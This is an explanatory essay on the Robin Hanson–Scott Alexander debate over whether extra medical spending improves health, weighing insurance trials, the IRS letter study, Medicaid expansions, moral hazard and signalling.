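In *Response to Scott Alexander on Medical Effectiveness*, Hanson accepted that other trials in Nicaragua, Cambodia and Mexico could not show whether medicine improves health, because they had not led people to use more medical care. The trials in Nicaragua and Cambodia made insurance cheaper, and the one in Mexico improved clinics and encouraged people to enrol. A trial that raises use only slightly has the same weakness to a lesser degree.

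### What Alexander and Hanson disagree about

Alexander first took Hanson to be claiming that medicine doesn't work at all, and answered that patients with the same disease now survive much longer. In 1995, 20% of heart attack patients died within 30 days, but by 2015 only 12.4% did, even though the patients were on average 2.7 years older. Drugs, procedures to reopen arteries and specialised wards would explain this more easily than better food or sanitation.

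Hanson replied that he had never called all medicine useless. In *The Elephant in the Brain*, he and Simler write that modern medicine is often very effective, and they ask whether spending $7,000 a year on it makes people healthier than spending $5,000. He also suggested that survival has improved partly because people are healthier in general and because screening finds milder cases. Screening is a better explanation for cancer than for heart attacks. But even if treatment explains all of the improvement, better survival after a heart attack shows that important care works, which leaves open whether the last $2,000 of spending improves health.

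They also disagree about which evidence to trust. Hanson prefers trials of insurance because researchers who test a particular drug can hide disappointing results or search for favorable ones. In Astral Codex Ten's *Response to Hanson On Health Care*, Alexander answers that since 2005 leading journals have required researchers to register trials in advance. He compares Hanson's method to testing whether guns kill by giving people vouchers for guns and counting murders. If only three more people in the voucher group shoot someone, the murder rate will hardly change, no matter how deadly guns are.

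Alexander is right that a direct trial is the better way to find out whether a drug works. An insurance trial instead tests whether people become healthier when they can get more of whatever care they and their doctors choose. They might not, even if most drugs work, because they may also get drugs they don't need.

Hanson had written that almost any way of halving medical spending would bring large gains, which sounded to Alexander as if it didn't matter whether doctors gave up antibiotics or useless back surgery. Hanson then clarified in Overcoming Bias' *Second Response to Alexander on Medicine* that people can recognise care of doubtful value. For example, they can look up independent reviews, ask how strongly their doctor recommends a treatment, or consider whether they would pay for it themselves. Alexander apologised for doubting him and called this position "not too far away from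 mine", though he still disagreed about the insurance trials.

Asking whether you would pay for the care yourself is a less reliable test than Hanson suggests. *The Health Insurance Experiment* (Brook, Keeler and colleagues, 2006) reports that patients in the RAND study cut highly effective and less effective care in roughly equal proportions when they had to pay. Dana Goldman, a health economist at RAND, raised a similar objection to Hanson's essay in 2007, saying that patients often give up care they need.

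Many experts share Hanson's view that the United States wastes a lot of money on medicine. Bet On It's *How Contrarian is the Hansonian View of Medicine?* quotes the Harvard economist David Cutler, who estimates that 25% of medical spending goes to unnecessary care and another 10% to unnecessary administration. But in Cato Unbound's *Use a Scalpel, Not a Meat Cleaver* (2007), Cutler argues for selective cuts, made by monitoring what doctors do and paying them more for better care.

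### Does insurance save lives?

A much larger experiment came about by accident in 2017. The American tax authority planned to write to 4.5 million people it had fined for not having health insurance, urging them to buy some, but it only had enough money to write to 3.9 million of them, whom it chose at random. Jacob Goldin, Ithai Lurie and Janet McCubbin found that the letters made people 1.3 percentage points more likely to get insurance. Over two years, the letters reduced the death rate among people aged 45 to 64 by 0.06 percentage points, or one fewer death for every 1,648 letters sent to that age group.

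Hanson doubted this result because it depends on which ages are included. It was significant at the 1% level for people aged 45 to 64, but the five other age ranges the researchers tested gave p-values between 4.4% and 32%. He also found the size of the effect implausible. The main estimate is that each month of insurance cut deaths by about 10%. If every month had the same effect, people insured for two years would be 13 times less likely to die than people with no insurance.

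Alexander published Goldin's emailed reply in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Hanson And Health Care*. Goldin wrote that younger adults rarely die and bought less insurance in response to the letters, so including them makes any effect harder to see. The first months of insurance may also help more than later ones, for instance if people finally see a doctor about an old problem. He added that the two groups had died at the same rate until the letters went out and then diverged, and that letters to people who already had insurance made no difference. He thinks the true effect is probably near the low end of his estimates. The study is good evidence that insurance saves some lives, but it can't reliably show how many.

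Newer research has found similar results. In *Saved by Medicaid* (2025), Angela Wyse and Bruce Meyer followed 37 million low-income American adults as states extended Medicaid to more people at different times. They registered their analysis plan in advance, which makes selective reporting a less likely explanation for the result. The expansions raised enrolment by 12 percentage points and reduced deaths in the whole group by 2.5%. If all the benefit went to the people who enrolled as a result, their risk of death fell by about 21% (2.5 divided by 12). However, states did not expand Medicaid at random, so other differences between them could have influenced the result.

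Wyse and Meyer estimate that the expansions cost about $179,000 for each year of life saved. Some care is far cheaper. *The Health Costs of Cost Sharing* compared 65-year-olds whose first-year budgets for subsidised drugs differed because of their month of birth. People were 13.9% more likely to die for each $100 a month less in their budget. Letting them keep their drugs would have cost about $11,300 for each year of life saved.

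These studies are strong evidence that more care can help, but weaker evidence against Hanson's claim about waste, because they concern people who had no insurance or had to give up drugs they were already taking. Extra care for well-insured patients, such as a fifth scan, could still be worthless.

### Insurance, caution and doctors' incentives

Even if half of all medical spending were useless, this would not show that people spend the money to display their concern. The most obvious alternative explanation is insurance, which can cause wasteful spending without any signalling, an effect economists call moral hazard. If a scan costs $1,000 and is worth $200 to a patient, she won't buy it with her own money, but she will if her insurer pays all but $50.

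The trials can't separate moral hazard from Hanson's explanation, because they define extra care as the care people choose when it becomes cheap, and moral hazard predicts that such care will be worth less than it costs. But moral hazard can't explain all medical spending, since families in the RAND trial kept buying most of their care when they had to pay for much of it. It also doesn't explain why voters and employees want such generous insurance. They may partly want to look after their families, or to be seen doing so, but people also like protection from large bills, and in America tax breaks make insurance through an employer cheaper.

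Caution can lead people to buy treatment that will probably do nothing. Alexander gives the example of a $300 helmet that a specialist recommended to correct the shape of his baby son's head. If a normal head shape is worth $30,000 to him, the helmet is worth buying even with only a 1% chance of working. Tests for rare diseases are similar. Most patients gain nothing from them, and a trial with a few thousand people may be too small to detect the benefit to the one patient whose cancer a doctor caught early.

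Patients also pay for relief and comfort that the trials hardly measured. One of Alexander's readers described an extremely painful ear infection that improved after antibiotics. A day or two less of such pain could be worth a lot to a patient, but it would not show up in a survey of general health a year later.

Doctors have their own reasons to provide too much care. Those who charge for each service earn more by doing more. Another reader quoted research on doctors in Iceland that attributed unnecessary antibiotics to pressure from patients, heavy workloads, the doctors' earnings and their uncertainty about the diagnosis. A doctor who prescribes something to please an anxious mother may be showing that he cares, so signalling could play a part too. But most of these reasons would remain even if nobody were judging his kindness.

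Signalling makes a more distinctive prediction, that people will buy too much of the care their relatives can see, such as operations and visits to specialists, and neglect cheap treatments that nobody notices. The 65-year-olds who stopped taking their pills seem to fit this pattern. Those at the highest risk of a heart attack cut back more than others on the drugs that would have helped them most. But the price of the pills had just risen sharply, and many of them probably didn't know how much stopping could harm them. In a survey, only a third of people that age thought that stopping their drugs for up to a month could have serious consequences.
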